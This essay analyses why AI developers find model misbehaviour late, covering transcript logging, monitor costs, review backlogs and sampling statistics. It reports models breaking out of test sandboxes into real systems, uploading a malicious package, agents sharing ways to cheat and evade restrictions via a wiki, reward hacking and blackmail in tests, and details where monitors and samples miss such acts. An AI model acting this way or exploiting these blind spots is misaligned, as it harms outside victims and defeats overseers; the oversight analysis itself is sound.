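# Why AI developers discover their models' misbehaviour late: log volume, review capacity and monitoring

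## What a developer records, and the steps from an act to its discovery

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model the AI company Anthropic was testing, broke into outside parties' computer systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic found the incident in August, in stored records of its tests. The company told the public on September 9, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

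Companies that build large AI models record what the models do in training, testing and use. These records are the main way a company can learn that a model has misbehaved. In several cases that came to light in 2026, weeks or months passed before anyone at the company recognised the misbehaviour.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. A program extracts the commands from the model's text, executes them and returns the results, and the model continues until the task ends or time runs out. Each attempt at a task is called a run, and its stored record is called a transcript.

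### What a transcript holds

A transcript begins with instructions from the developer or user. It then records the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers), its tool calls and their results, in a cycle that often repeats without a human message in between. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, urged developers to retain such logs and give investigators access on request, because rival explanations of an incident are hard to test without them. An agent that sends private data to a stranger may have obeyed hostile instructions hidden in a web page or misread its user's request, and the chain of thought can help to show which. Public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and usually lack this material, so the developer is often the only party able to examine it.

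Some transcripts are very long. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, took about 1,880 actions in one of three incidents that Anthropic had already made public in July. According to a timeline Anthropic published later, the model reached the open internet at about action 30. In the 60s it settled on a plan to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. At action 81 it wrote that the registry's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but at action 82 it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It published the package at around action 1,400, and fifteen outside machines installed it. To see that anything was wrong, a reader would have had to reach actions 81 and 82 and know that the machine should have had no connection.

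The record also has gaps. Models do not always state everything that affects their choices, as Anthropic cautioned about its own reading of these transcripts, and a transcript holds only what passed between the model and its tools. Anthropic's prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the network settings were wrong, so someone who trusted the prompt would have read a real break-in as part of the exercise. Anthropic conceded in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

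### Where transcripts come from, and who reads them

Some of a developer's records come from training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer sets the model a task that a program can score, runs many attempts, called episodes, and adjusts the model so that whatever earned high scores becomes more likely. The task and its automatic score together are called an RL environment. Because a program does the scoring, training can run without anyone reading the episodes.

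That arrangement leaves room for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In an example Anthropic gave from the training of Mythos 5, the model worked out that the correct answer was 7 but submitted 6 because it thought the answer key probably had 6. If the key did have 6, the model earned full marks where 7 would have earned none, and a developer who saw only the score could not have detected the trick.

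According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company screens training environments in advance for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, then monitors episodes during training. The screening found many faults but missed some, and the model trained on the ones it missed. Anthropic had not measured how effective the screening was.

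Before release, developers run evaluations to find out what a model can do, including what harm it could do. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. (Elsewhere in this subject, a flag is a mark on a transcript that needs a closer look.) Developers want to know whether the model got the text. Outside firms build some of these exercises and help to run them, so a partner can be responsible for a fault in the set-up. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described two incidents in such outside tests of its models. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access to give the agents conditions closer to a real attacker's. In the other, a misconfiguration at Irregular, a security-testing firm that also works with Anthropic, had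 left open a connection that was supposed to be shut.

Developers also run evaluations of this kind without the safeguards they ship with released models, because they want to measure the underlying ability. Containment then depends largely on the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems.

Employees' use of models is a third source. Anthropic reported that its staff relied heavily on Mythos Preview for coding and generating data, in some settings with little human interaction. An agent may hand part of a job to other agents, which leave their own logs. The employee who set the task will usually look at the finished code but may have no reason to check how the agent obtained its permissions.

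Public deployment produces transcripts too, from customers' conversations and from agents working on customers' behalf. The user reads the answer, and the developer's automatic checks largely guard against misuse by people. These transcripts can contain private information, which is one reason a developer cannot share them freely for inspection.

In all four sources, somebody wants a product from the run (a score, a capability figure, working code or an answer) and can get it without opening the transcript. To examine the rest of the run, developers rely on monitors, which are programs, often language models, that read transcripts or actions and flag the suspicious ones. Monitoring can happen offline, after the run has ended, or live, when it can stop a run in progress.

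### From act to disclosure

Accident investigators in aviation and medicine have long treated an accident as the end of a chain of causes, running from an organisation's habits down to one person's slip. Ezell and colleagues carried that approach over to AI agents to explain why incidents happen. The same approach helps with the separate matter of why people find out late. Between a model's act and public knowledge of it lie seven steps:

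1. The model acts.
2. A logging system records the run.
3. A person or a monitor examines the record.
4. The reader or monitor flags it as suspicious.
5. Someone understands what happened, including whether it was real and how serious it was.
6. That person escalates the matter to people with the authority to stop the run, investigate or repair the damage.
7. The developer discloses it to those affected, to the authorities or to the public.

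The evidence that recording usually works is fairly good. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence from its logs. The large reservation is that the catalogue can only contain incidents that somebody found, and a successful erasure would tend to keep a case off the list.

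Each of the later steps has failed at least once. Nobody had examined the January transcript, because Anthropic's first search left out the set of files that contained it. After the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic tested one of its newer offline monitors and found that it probably would not have raised the alarm, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated influenced the monitor as well. At OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert on June 27 about agents using an improvised message board to move through a network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

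These failures look alike from outside because the run continues or ends normally, the developer issues no notice, and the victim may not know. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had broken into, the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions. But the failures need different remedies. More reading capacity would not have helped on June 27, when the alert had already reached a person, and a more experienced person on call could not have acted on a file that no one had opened.

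### Two delays

The discovery delay is the time from an act to the developer's recognition of it, and the disclosure delay is the further time until outsiders hear of it. A breach in Australia involved both. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) puts OpenAI's discovery in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a chronology drawn from government emails, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of past runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on September 10.

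The discovery delay was therefore between six and eight weeks, and the disclosure delay was between four and six weeks. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff noticed it a day later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

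A developer that discovers an incident late may still disclose it quickly. Some of the intrusions that Anthropic announced in July dated from April, so the company took around three months to discover them. It notified its partner and began contacting the victims three days after identifying the incidents, and went public three days after that. OpenAI was faster to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and disclosed this the next day.

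The length of the discovery delay in the Hugging Face case depends on which act it is measured from. Fortune dated the activities that led up to the breach to May and the main part of the attack to July 8, so the delay was either at least two months or twelve days. Hugging Face, the victim, was quicker by either measure and announced a breach on July 16. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

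### Concealment and misjudgement

A developer that stays silent for a long time may still have noticed the misbehaviour. It may have known and kept quiet, or known and thought it minor. An episode from 2026 supports both readings. From May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions. Independent researchers found the edits in late August. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cited two unnamed people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it secret.

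Some circumstantial evidence suggests that OpenAI knew. Fortune (2026), citing the researchers' findings, reported that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers inferred that employees had seen the edits and shut the agents down. It is harder to establish why the company then said nothing. Reuters' sources said that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation, and said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so did not belong in the report on it.

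OpenAI's explanation points to misjudgement. According to SiliconANGLE, the company had taken the wiki edits for misbehaviour of a kind it had already described in research on its coding agents and in safety notes for an earlier model. On that account, the edits seemed familiar and so never entered the process for handling security breaches. This is plausible, though it is also the explanation that a company with something to hide would prefer. Internal messages from the time could settle the question, but outsiders do not have them. In a statement quoted in LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, OpenAI accepted that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident mentions a separate, continuing review of how the company responds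 to alignment incidents that arise in training.

A developer can also misjudge an incident after it has been disclosed. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, six weeks after the facts became public, the company had examined the transcripts in more depth and concluded that the models' reasoning had leaned towards believing they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

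Developers record far more than anyone can read, but Anthropic's July review gives reason to doubt that volume fully explains late discovery. On July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, the company began searching 141,006 evaluation runs for signs of internet access, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. The records had gone unremarked for up to three months, until someone had a definite thing to look for. Volume did play a part, since Anthropic cited it as one reason for relying on an automated search, and that search missed the files with the January break-in. Whether more reading would be enough to shorten the delay depends on how much of it comes from the quantity of transcripts and how much from the other steps between an act and its discovery.

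## How much there is to read and how much can be read

Finding and correcting a fault from a stored transcript involves three jobs. First, a person or a program has to read the transcript. If the reader flags suspected misbehaviour, somebody has to adjudicate the flag by deciding whether the misbehaviour really happened and how much it matters. If it does matter, engineers have to repair whatever allowed it, such as a faulty scoring program, an open network connection or a habit the model acquired in training. People tend to call all three jobs "review", but a developer can have ample capacity for one and very little for another.

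Each job supplies work to the next, so the slowest one limits the whole process. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's monitors can read a million transcripts a week, its staff can adjudicate 100 flags and its engineers can repair 30 faults. However fast the monitors become, the company will recognise at most 100 problems a week and correct at most 30. The discovery delay ends when staff adjudicate a flag, because until then nobody at the company knows that anything happened. Repair still matters, because a fault keeps producing misbehaviour, and therefore more flags, until engineers fix it.

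### Reading by people

After finding the January break-in, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and others from many other evaluations, RL environments and subagents (agents given part of a job by another agent).

People could not realistically have read all 481 million transcripts. At an assumed five minutes each, reading them would take about 40 million hours. A full-time employee works around 1,800 hours a year, so that is roughly 22,000 person-years.

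Five minutes is also far too short to read the transcripts that turned out to matter. According to Anthropic, the runs in its four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A reader who spent ten seconds on each of the Mythos 5 run's 1,881 actions would need more than five hours for that run alone. In five minutes, that reader would reach only action 30 and miss the revealing remarks at actions 81 and 82.

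Many other transcripts, including subagent logs, are probably short, so five minutes may be too high an average. Even at one minute each, reading every transcript would take about 4,450 person-years.

To check the automated scoring it relied on for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had researchers spend tens of hours closely reading transcripts from key settings, including RL monitoring. They chose a substantial minority of these without relying on a model's scores, for example by random sampling or by searching for particular strings of text. At five minutes per transcript, fifty hours of reading would cover 600. That is enough to catch a monitor's repeated mistakes, but it is a tiny fraction of what a training run produces.

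### Reading by machine

Language models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average somewhat less than a word, and developers charge customers by the token. If a transcript averages 20,000 tokens and a capable model costs $4 for every million tokens it reads, reading one transcript costs eight cents. Reading 481 million transcripts once costs about $38 million, or around $1,700 for each person-year of reading it replaces. The transcript length and the price are both guesses, and a developer that runs its own model pays for the computing rather than the list price, so the true cost could be several times higher or lower.

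| Set of transcripts | Number | People, at five minutes each | One machine pass, at eight cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs in Anthropic's July search | 141,006 | 6.5 person-years | $11,000 |
| Transcripts that Claude read in the wider search | 9.2 million | 426 person-years | $736,000 |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 22,300 person-years | $38 million |

The middle row is there because Anthropic did not pay for a model to read every transcript. It first ran a cheaper scan for traces such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan picked out.

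Anthropic's account of the search doesn't give the cost of producing the 481 million runs, so comparing it with the cost of monitoring takes similar guesswork. If the model wrote half of each transcript, and writing costs $20 per million tokens, five times as much as reading, then the writing alone cost about $96 million. That leaves out the text the model had to read as it worked, so on these assumptions one monitoring pass would add at most 40% to the total. This is a serious expense, but a company that could afford the runs could probably afford to have a model read them once.

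Monitoring costs least when the monitor reads each transcript only once, but Anthropic runs one of its monitors many times within a single transcript. That monitor reads the prompt as well as the model's latest output, and in an agent's run the prompt normally contains everything that has happened so far. If a run has 20 actions and each adds 1,000 tokens, a monitor that reads the finished run once reads 20,000 tokens. A monitor that checks after every action reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 210,000. Checking a run of *n* actions at every step means reading *tn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, where *t* is the number of tokens each action adds, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the cost of monitoring it. For 481 million runs of this size, the cost would rise from $38 million to about $400 million, before discounts for text the model has just processed.

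Long runs are also hard to monitor because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). The Mythos 5 run exceeded that window twice, at about actions 870 and 1,690, and each time the system compressed the earlier material to make room. A monitor with a window of similar size would have to read such a transcript in pieces, and could easily miss the connection between an early clue and a much later act.

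Machine reading works best when the developer knows what it is looking for, as Anthropic did in its July search for signs of internet access. A later case involved far more text. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a software setting disabled the filters on conversations with outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic then had a model search the transcripts it had kept. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, the model picked out 62 transcripts, excluding the company's own deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. One person could read 62 transcripts in a day, but people did not go through the rest, so the reassurance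 depends on how well the model chose which ones to flag.

### From flags to decisions

Deciding whether a flagged passage shows real misbehaviour takes longer than reading it, because the reviewer often needs facts that aren't in it. A reviewer of one of Anthropic's July incidents would have had to find out whether a web address belonged to a real company and whether the test machine really was offline, and could not have learned either from the prompt. An in-depth investigation takes even longer. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, which comprised seven runs, allows an initial eight weeks.

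Anthropic faced this limit even in its own study of the incidents. It used language models to classify thousands of short pieces of reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, and acknowledged that it could not check all of the classifications by hand.

A small shortfall in adjudication quickly creates a long backlog. Suppose 120 flags arrive each week and reviewers, working at full capacity, can adjudicate 100. They deal with five of every six flags, but the queue still grows by 20 a week. If it starts empty, 520 flags are waiting after 26 weeks, and a new flag will wait 5.2 weeks if reviewers take them in order of arrival.

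Suppose the developer had instead started by doubling the number of transcripts its monitors read, and flags had doubled to 240 a week. The queue would have grown by 140 a week and reached 3,640 after 26 weeks, so a new flag would have waited 36 weeks. Reading more transcripts without adding people to judge the flags would have delayed each discovery.

A team also needs spare capacity to keep its queue short, though a manager might see reviewers' idle time as waste. In the simplest model in queueing theory, where flags arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from a flag's arrival to a decision is one divided by the difference between capacity and arrivals. If a team can review 100 flags a week and 95 arrive, the average is a fifth of a week, or one working day. If 99 arrive, it is a full week.

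Reviewers can review the most serious flags first, which keeps urgent cases from waiting as long as the monitor grades them correctly. A serious case that the monitor grades as mild may wait indefinitely, because flags graded as more serious keep arriving.

The published figures for human review are small. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI control researchers, who work on containing models that might misbehave, manually reviewed on the order of 50 transcripts a week from its monitoring of internal use. The August risk report still put the figure at about 50, according to ai.rud.is. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic found that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older oversight methods.

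Anthropic's main monitor of prompts and outputs flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read, and a second automated stage removed 95% of those flags. At an assumed million exchanges a week, the monitor would flag 10,000, and 500 would remain after the second stage. This part of the system presents around 30 transcript summaries a week to a researcher. Several flagged exchanges may come from one transcript, which would narrow the gap between 500 and 30, but the software would probably still have to rank the remaining exchanges and leave some unread.

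OpenAI's numbers are of the same order. SecurityBrief reported that the company's monitor processed tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations, or some 46 a week, triggered alerts of moderate severity. These went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. Staff deliberately testing the system triggered many of the alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, people looked at no more than one moderate alert for every 20,000 transcripts.

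These figures don't measure how much misbehaviour there is. Neither includes the number of reviewers or the time they spend on each case, and they aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts transcripts that people reviewed and OpenAI counts alerts. More importantly, a developer decides how suspicious a transcript must look before a person sees it. If reviewers are short of time, the developer can raise that threshold until they can review everything that is flagged. The team then appears to be keeping up because no backlog forms, but doubtful cases below the threshold go unexamined. A small team could handle about 46 alerts a week, and that number could reflect a precise monitor, a high threshold or some of both.

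### Anthropic's backlog of training environments

Anthropic has described a backlog in checking RL environments. Reviewing environments is in one respect more efficient than reviewing episodes, because one environment can produce many episodes, and finding a fault in its task or scoring explains all the episodes that exploited it. The company had worked on checking environments since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it had noticed only late in training. By 2026 its automated screening had grown from a few classifiers to a system that covered every environment.

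Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that that system fell behind in spring 2026. The company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to adjudicate each one that was flagged. Reward hacks and misconfigurations had begun to outpace the staff's ability to filter or fix them. All three jobs were therefore under strain, including the reading, which was automated. Anthropic had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. When it traced the cause to several misconfigurations, it found other problems in code that had grown untidy over time.

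In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and reward had to meet a common specification, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after they had been fixed.

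This fits the queueing account fairly well. A freeze cuts arrivals, which are the quickest thing to change when reviewers are scarce and take time to train. In the invented example, a four-week freeze would let reviewers clear 400 of the 520 waiting flags. But if flags then arrived at the old rate, the queue would be back at 520 after another 20 weeks. Only a lasting change in the arrival rate or the review rate prevents that. Anthropic's common specification should reduce the number of faulty environments that people submit, but the new certification adds work for reviewers, so together they could shorten or lengthen the queue.

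This evidence comes only from Anthropic, in a post written after its incidents became public, when the company had an interest in showing that it had acted early. The post omits the queue length, the number of reviewers and the total number of environments, so it supports the claim that faults arrived faster than people could deal with them, but not an estimate of how long any one flag waited. Volume also doesn't explain all of the delay, because reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms.

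Manual review was again a constraint in August. After the July incidents, Anthropic had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from them. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some of the high-risk environments still needed manual review and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

How easily a fault can be repaired depends on its kind. When an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, its owner can correct the scoring program, and the developer can stop training on it in the meantime, though this means losing some practice material. A habit that the model has already learned is harder to remove. Anthropic's tests had shown that its models would sometimes resort to blackmail when working as agents, and the company reported that the remedies took several months to develop. It had deliberately left other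 known problems alone, such as models reporting suspected wrongdoing on their own initiative, because it had not done the analysis of causes needed for a sound remedy. Anthropic also assigns large investigations mainly to major problems, and is less likely to pursue rare failures with no clear route to serious harm. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but some of the faults left for later may matter more than they first appear to.

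Raising capacity means taking people from other work. From April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it said that its product teams paused work on most new features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security. The aim was to strengthen the company's defences in general, not specifically to clear the environment backlog, but the moves give an idea of how much other work a developer gives up when it decides that safety work has fallen too far behind.

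None of these shortages accounts well for the evaluation incidents that Anthropic found in July. Before then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Automated review of all 141,006 runs would have cost about $11,000 at eight cents each, or about $1.1 million if the runs were a hundred times longer than assumed. A shortage of people to review flagged runs is a more plausible explanation. If a monitor had flagged 1% of the runs, researchers reviewing 50 a week would have needed 28 weeks to review the 1,410 flags. A general monitor would probably flag hacking exercises much more often than that, because the model is supposed to break into things. But a monitor that checked only for unexpected internet access would have avoided most of those flags, and Anthropic's July search showed that such a check was feasible. The company could have found these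 incidents earlier, but it had not directed its review capacity at the transcripts that contained them.

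## What a sample misses and what no monitor covers

Coverage is the share of runs that a monitor or person examines. If monitors or people examine one in ten of a developer's evaluation runs, its evaluation coverage is 10%. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer wants to learn.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model cheats on tasks, and the true rate is 5%. A random sample of 1,000 runs will contain about 50 cases, and the estimated rate will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. That accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the full set, so 1,000 runs work about as well for a set of 140 million as for a set of 140,000.

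The share of runs sampled matters when the developer wants to find a particular event. In its July 2026 search of 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. Four were attempts at one exercise and hit the same organisation, and the other two were separate incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs measures common cheating quite well, but it would miss all six of these runs 96% of the time. A severe run is no more likely than any other to enter a random sample, and a single run put malicious software on fifteen outside machines.

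### The chance of missing every case

Let *s* be the share of runs that the developer samples, *r* the monitor's recall (the share of real cases, among those it examines, that it flags) and *k* the number of affected runs. The developer catches a given affected run only if the sample includes it and the monitor then flags it, which happens with probability s·r. The probability of missing all *k* runs is therefore

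(1 − s·r)^k

Anthropic's posts don't give the size of the sample it used before July, so this example assumes a 10% sample and perfect recall. The company would then miss a single-run incident 90% of the time and the four-run incident about 66% of the time. It would have a 53% chance of missing all six runs, and so seeing no break-in at all, even after reading 14,100 transcripts.

| Share of runs sampled | Chance of missing a single-run incident | Chance of missing a four-run incident | Chance of missing all six runs |
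|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 94% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 53% |
| 25% | 75% | 32% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The company would have to sample about 39% of the runs, or some 55,000 transcripts, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. One may be enough, because a reviewer who finds one break-in will look for others. If the company had to find all three incidents by sampling alone, a 39% sample would succeed only about 13% of the time, because two of the incidents occurred in just one run each and the sample would have to include both runs. A 95% chance of finding all three would require sampling about 97.5% of the runs.

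Imperfect recall raises these figures. At 70% recall, the required sample rises from 39% to 56% of transcripts. If recall is below about 39%, even reading every transcript won't give a 95% chance of catching at least one of the six.

Sampling saves a great deal when people read the runs, but little here if a model reads them. At the price assumed earlier, having a model read 39% of the runs instead of all of them would save less than $7,000.

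The formula assumes that the affected runs enter the sample and trigger the monitor independently of one another. Either assumption can be wrong. If a developer samples whole exercises instead of individual runs, the four attempts at one exercise are sampled together or not at all, so a 10% sample misses them 90% of the time, not 66%. Monitors also tend to repeat their mistakes. A monitor that misses one run because the prompt says there is no internet access would probably miss the other three for the same reason. With 50% recall and independent errors, a monitor that checks every run would miss all four about 6% of the time. If it always flagged either all four or none, it would miss them half the time.

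### What a clean sample rules out

A developer that finds no misbehaviour in a random sample of runs can still estimate an upper limit on how common it is. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random runs contain no case is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it puts the upper limit at about 3/n with 95% confidence.

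A researcher who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts and finds nothing has ruled out only rates above roughly 6%. Finding nothing in a 10% sample of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have ruled out rates above one in 4,700, but the full set could still have contained about 30 affected runs, five times as many as there turned out to be. These limits assume that the reader recognises every case. If the reader recognises only half, the limit for the full set doubles to about 60 runs.

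To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a developer would need to review about three million transcripts and find no failures. Even a rate that low can matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with that rate and a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average.

### Reading the riskiest runs first

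A developer can improve its odds of catching an incident by sampling dangerous tasks more heavily than harmless ones. Suppose it has time to read 14,100 of 141,000 runs, and it labels a tenth of the runs high-risk. It could read 80% of the high-risk runs and use the remaining 2,820 readings to cover about 2.2% of the rest. It would then miss a single-run incident in the high-risk group 20% of the time, down from 90% with uniform sampling, but would miss one elsewhere about 98% of the time.

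On average, sampling by risk beats a uniform sample as long as the incident has more than a 10% chance of being in the high-risk group, which contains 10% of all runs. Sampling by risk is therefore usually sensible, because the labels only have to be better than chance. But someone has to guess in advance where the danger lies, and a wrong guess affects every sample. Suppose one incident occurs each month in a category that the developer has labelled safe. After a year, a uniform 10% sample would have missed all twelve about 28% of the time, compared with about 76% for the risk-based sample.

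The exercises in which Anthropic's models broke out could have been classed as either high or low risk. The models were running without their usual safeguards and had been told to break into something, which was a reason to class the exercises as high risk. But the scenarios were fictional, and Anthropic acknowledged that a test range with nothing real inside it "may appear to be low-risk". In hindsight, the fictional setting offered no protection once the machines were connected to the internet.

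Labels can also draw on how a run went. The practical guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends looking at runs that hit tool errors, runs that came close to a length limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. It also suggests comparing tasks, since a model that solves hard ones while failing easy ones may have found a shortcut. Some of these signs would probably have helped here. The Mythos 5 run was exceptionally long, and the four runs that hit one organisation began with the model struggling to reach its intended target. The guide also suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts to get through more of them. A reader who did that with the Mythos 5 run would have skipped the malicious upload, which came about three-quarters of the way through.

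Developers can limit the damage from wrongly guessing which tasks are risky by reserving part of their review capacity for a random sample of all tasks, including those that look harmless. The sample will rarely catch a one-off event, but it can reveal a fairly common problem in a category labelled safe, and the developer can then change the label.

### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

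Since 2025 researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often a model does something too rare to show up in an ordinary sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's probability of producing the behaviour, because a query that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on another attempt. These probabilities are informative even when no single answer was harmful. They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, fit a line to how those probabilities rise as the set of queries grows, and extend the line to a much larger set.

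Forecasts of misuse that used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That helps in deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but a factor of ten either way is a wide margin. The method depends heavily on which ten queries happen to rank highest. It also assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use.

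Angell and colleagues show how much testing one answer per query can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When it answered each request once, always choosing its likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times more likely there than in the original, the estimated rate in the original is (100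 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 answers would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

Importance sampling has a similar guessing problem. If the altered model seldom fails in the way the original does, the few relevant samples receive huge weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the altered model produces plenty of other failures.

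A third approach searches for rare behaviour in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores a batch of replies for severity, keeps the prompts behind the worst ones, and generates new prompts whose replies are at least as bad. It repeats this with a higher threshold each time. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages lead to behaviour that one original prompt in a thousand would produce. The method estimated some probabilities with as few as 200 replies, and it works without access to a model's internals. But the researchers tested it only on replies that were far too long or repetitive. Their prompts were also artificial, so they caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

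These methods would have helped Anthropic only indirectly. They generate new answers to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, so they can't locate a particular old transcript. The experiments also scored single replies, which are far easier to repeat than an agent's run of ten hours or more. Most importantly, the break-ins depended on a network fault as well as on the model. In a properly sealed copy of the exercise, the model could not have reached a real company no matter how many times researchers repeated the run.

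*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to that difficulty. It defines a blind spot as a situation that the agent under audit often meets but that the existing logs seldom contain. The auditor chooses a limited number of extra runs to fill these gaps and combines them with the logs. The basic design assumes that the auditor already knows how the environment responds to each action and how often the agent reaches each situation. That assumption may not hold for a developer with a misconfigured network, whose picture of the environment is mistaken.

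### Runs that no monitor reads

The calculations so far assume that every run has some chance of being selected. Where no monitor covers the runs, *s* is zero and the chance of missing every case is 100%, whatever the monitor's recall and however many runs misbehave. A survey statistician would call this a fault in the sampling frame, the list from which a sample is drawn, because a run missing from the list can't be selected.

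A single company-wide coverage figure can hide such a gap. A developer that reads ten million coding transcripts but none of its 100,000 evaluation runs has 99% coverage overall, yet will miss everything that happens in its evaluations. Coverage figures are informative only when developers report them separately for training, evaluations, employee use and customer use.

Anthropic's security drive, which began in April, included more monitoring of the agents its staff used. In August the company wrote, "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but had otherwise generally relied on reviewing a sample afterwards. It is unclear from this account whether the sample included a small share of the third-party runs or none. A larger sample would help only in the first case.

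After the incidents, the company ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. It found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Earlier reviews had missed these faults, some of which were probably easier to fix than a breach of somebody else's system.

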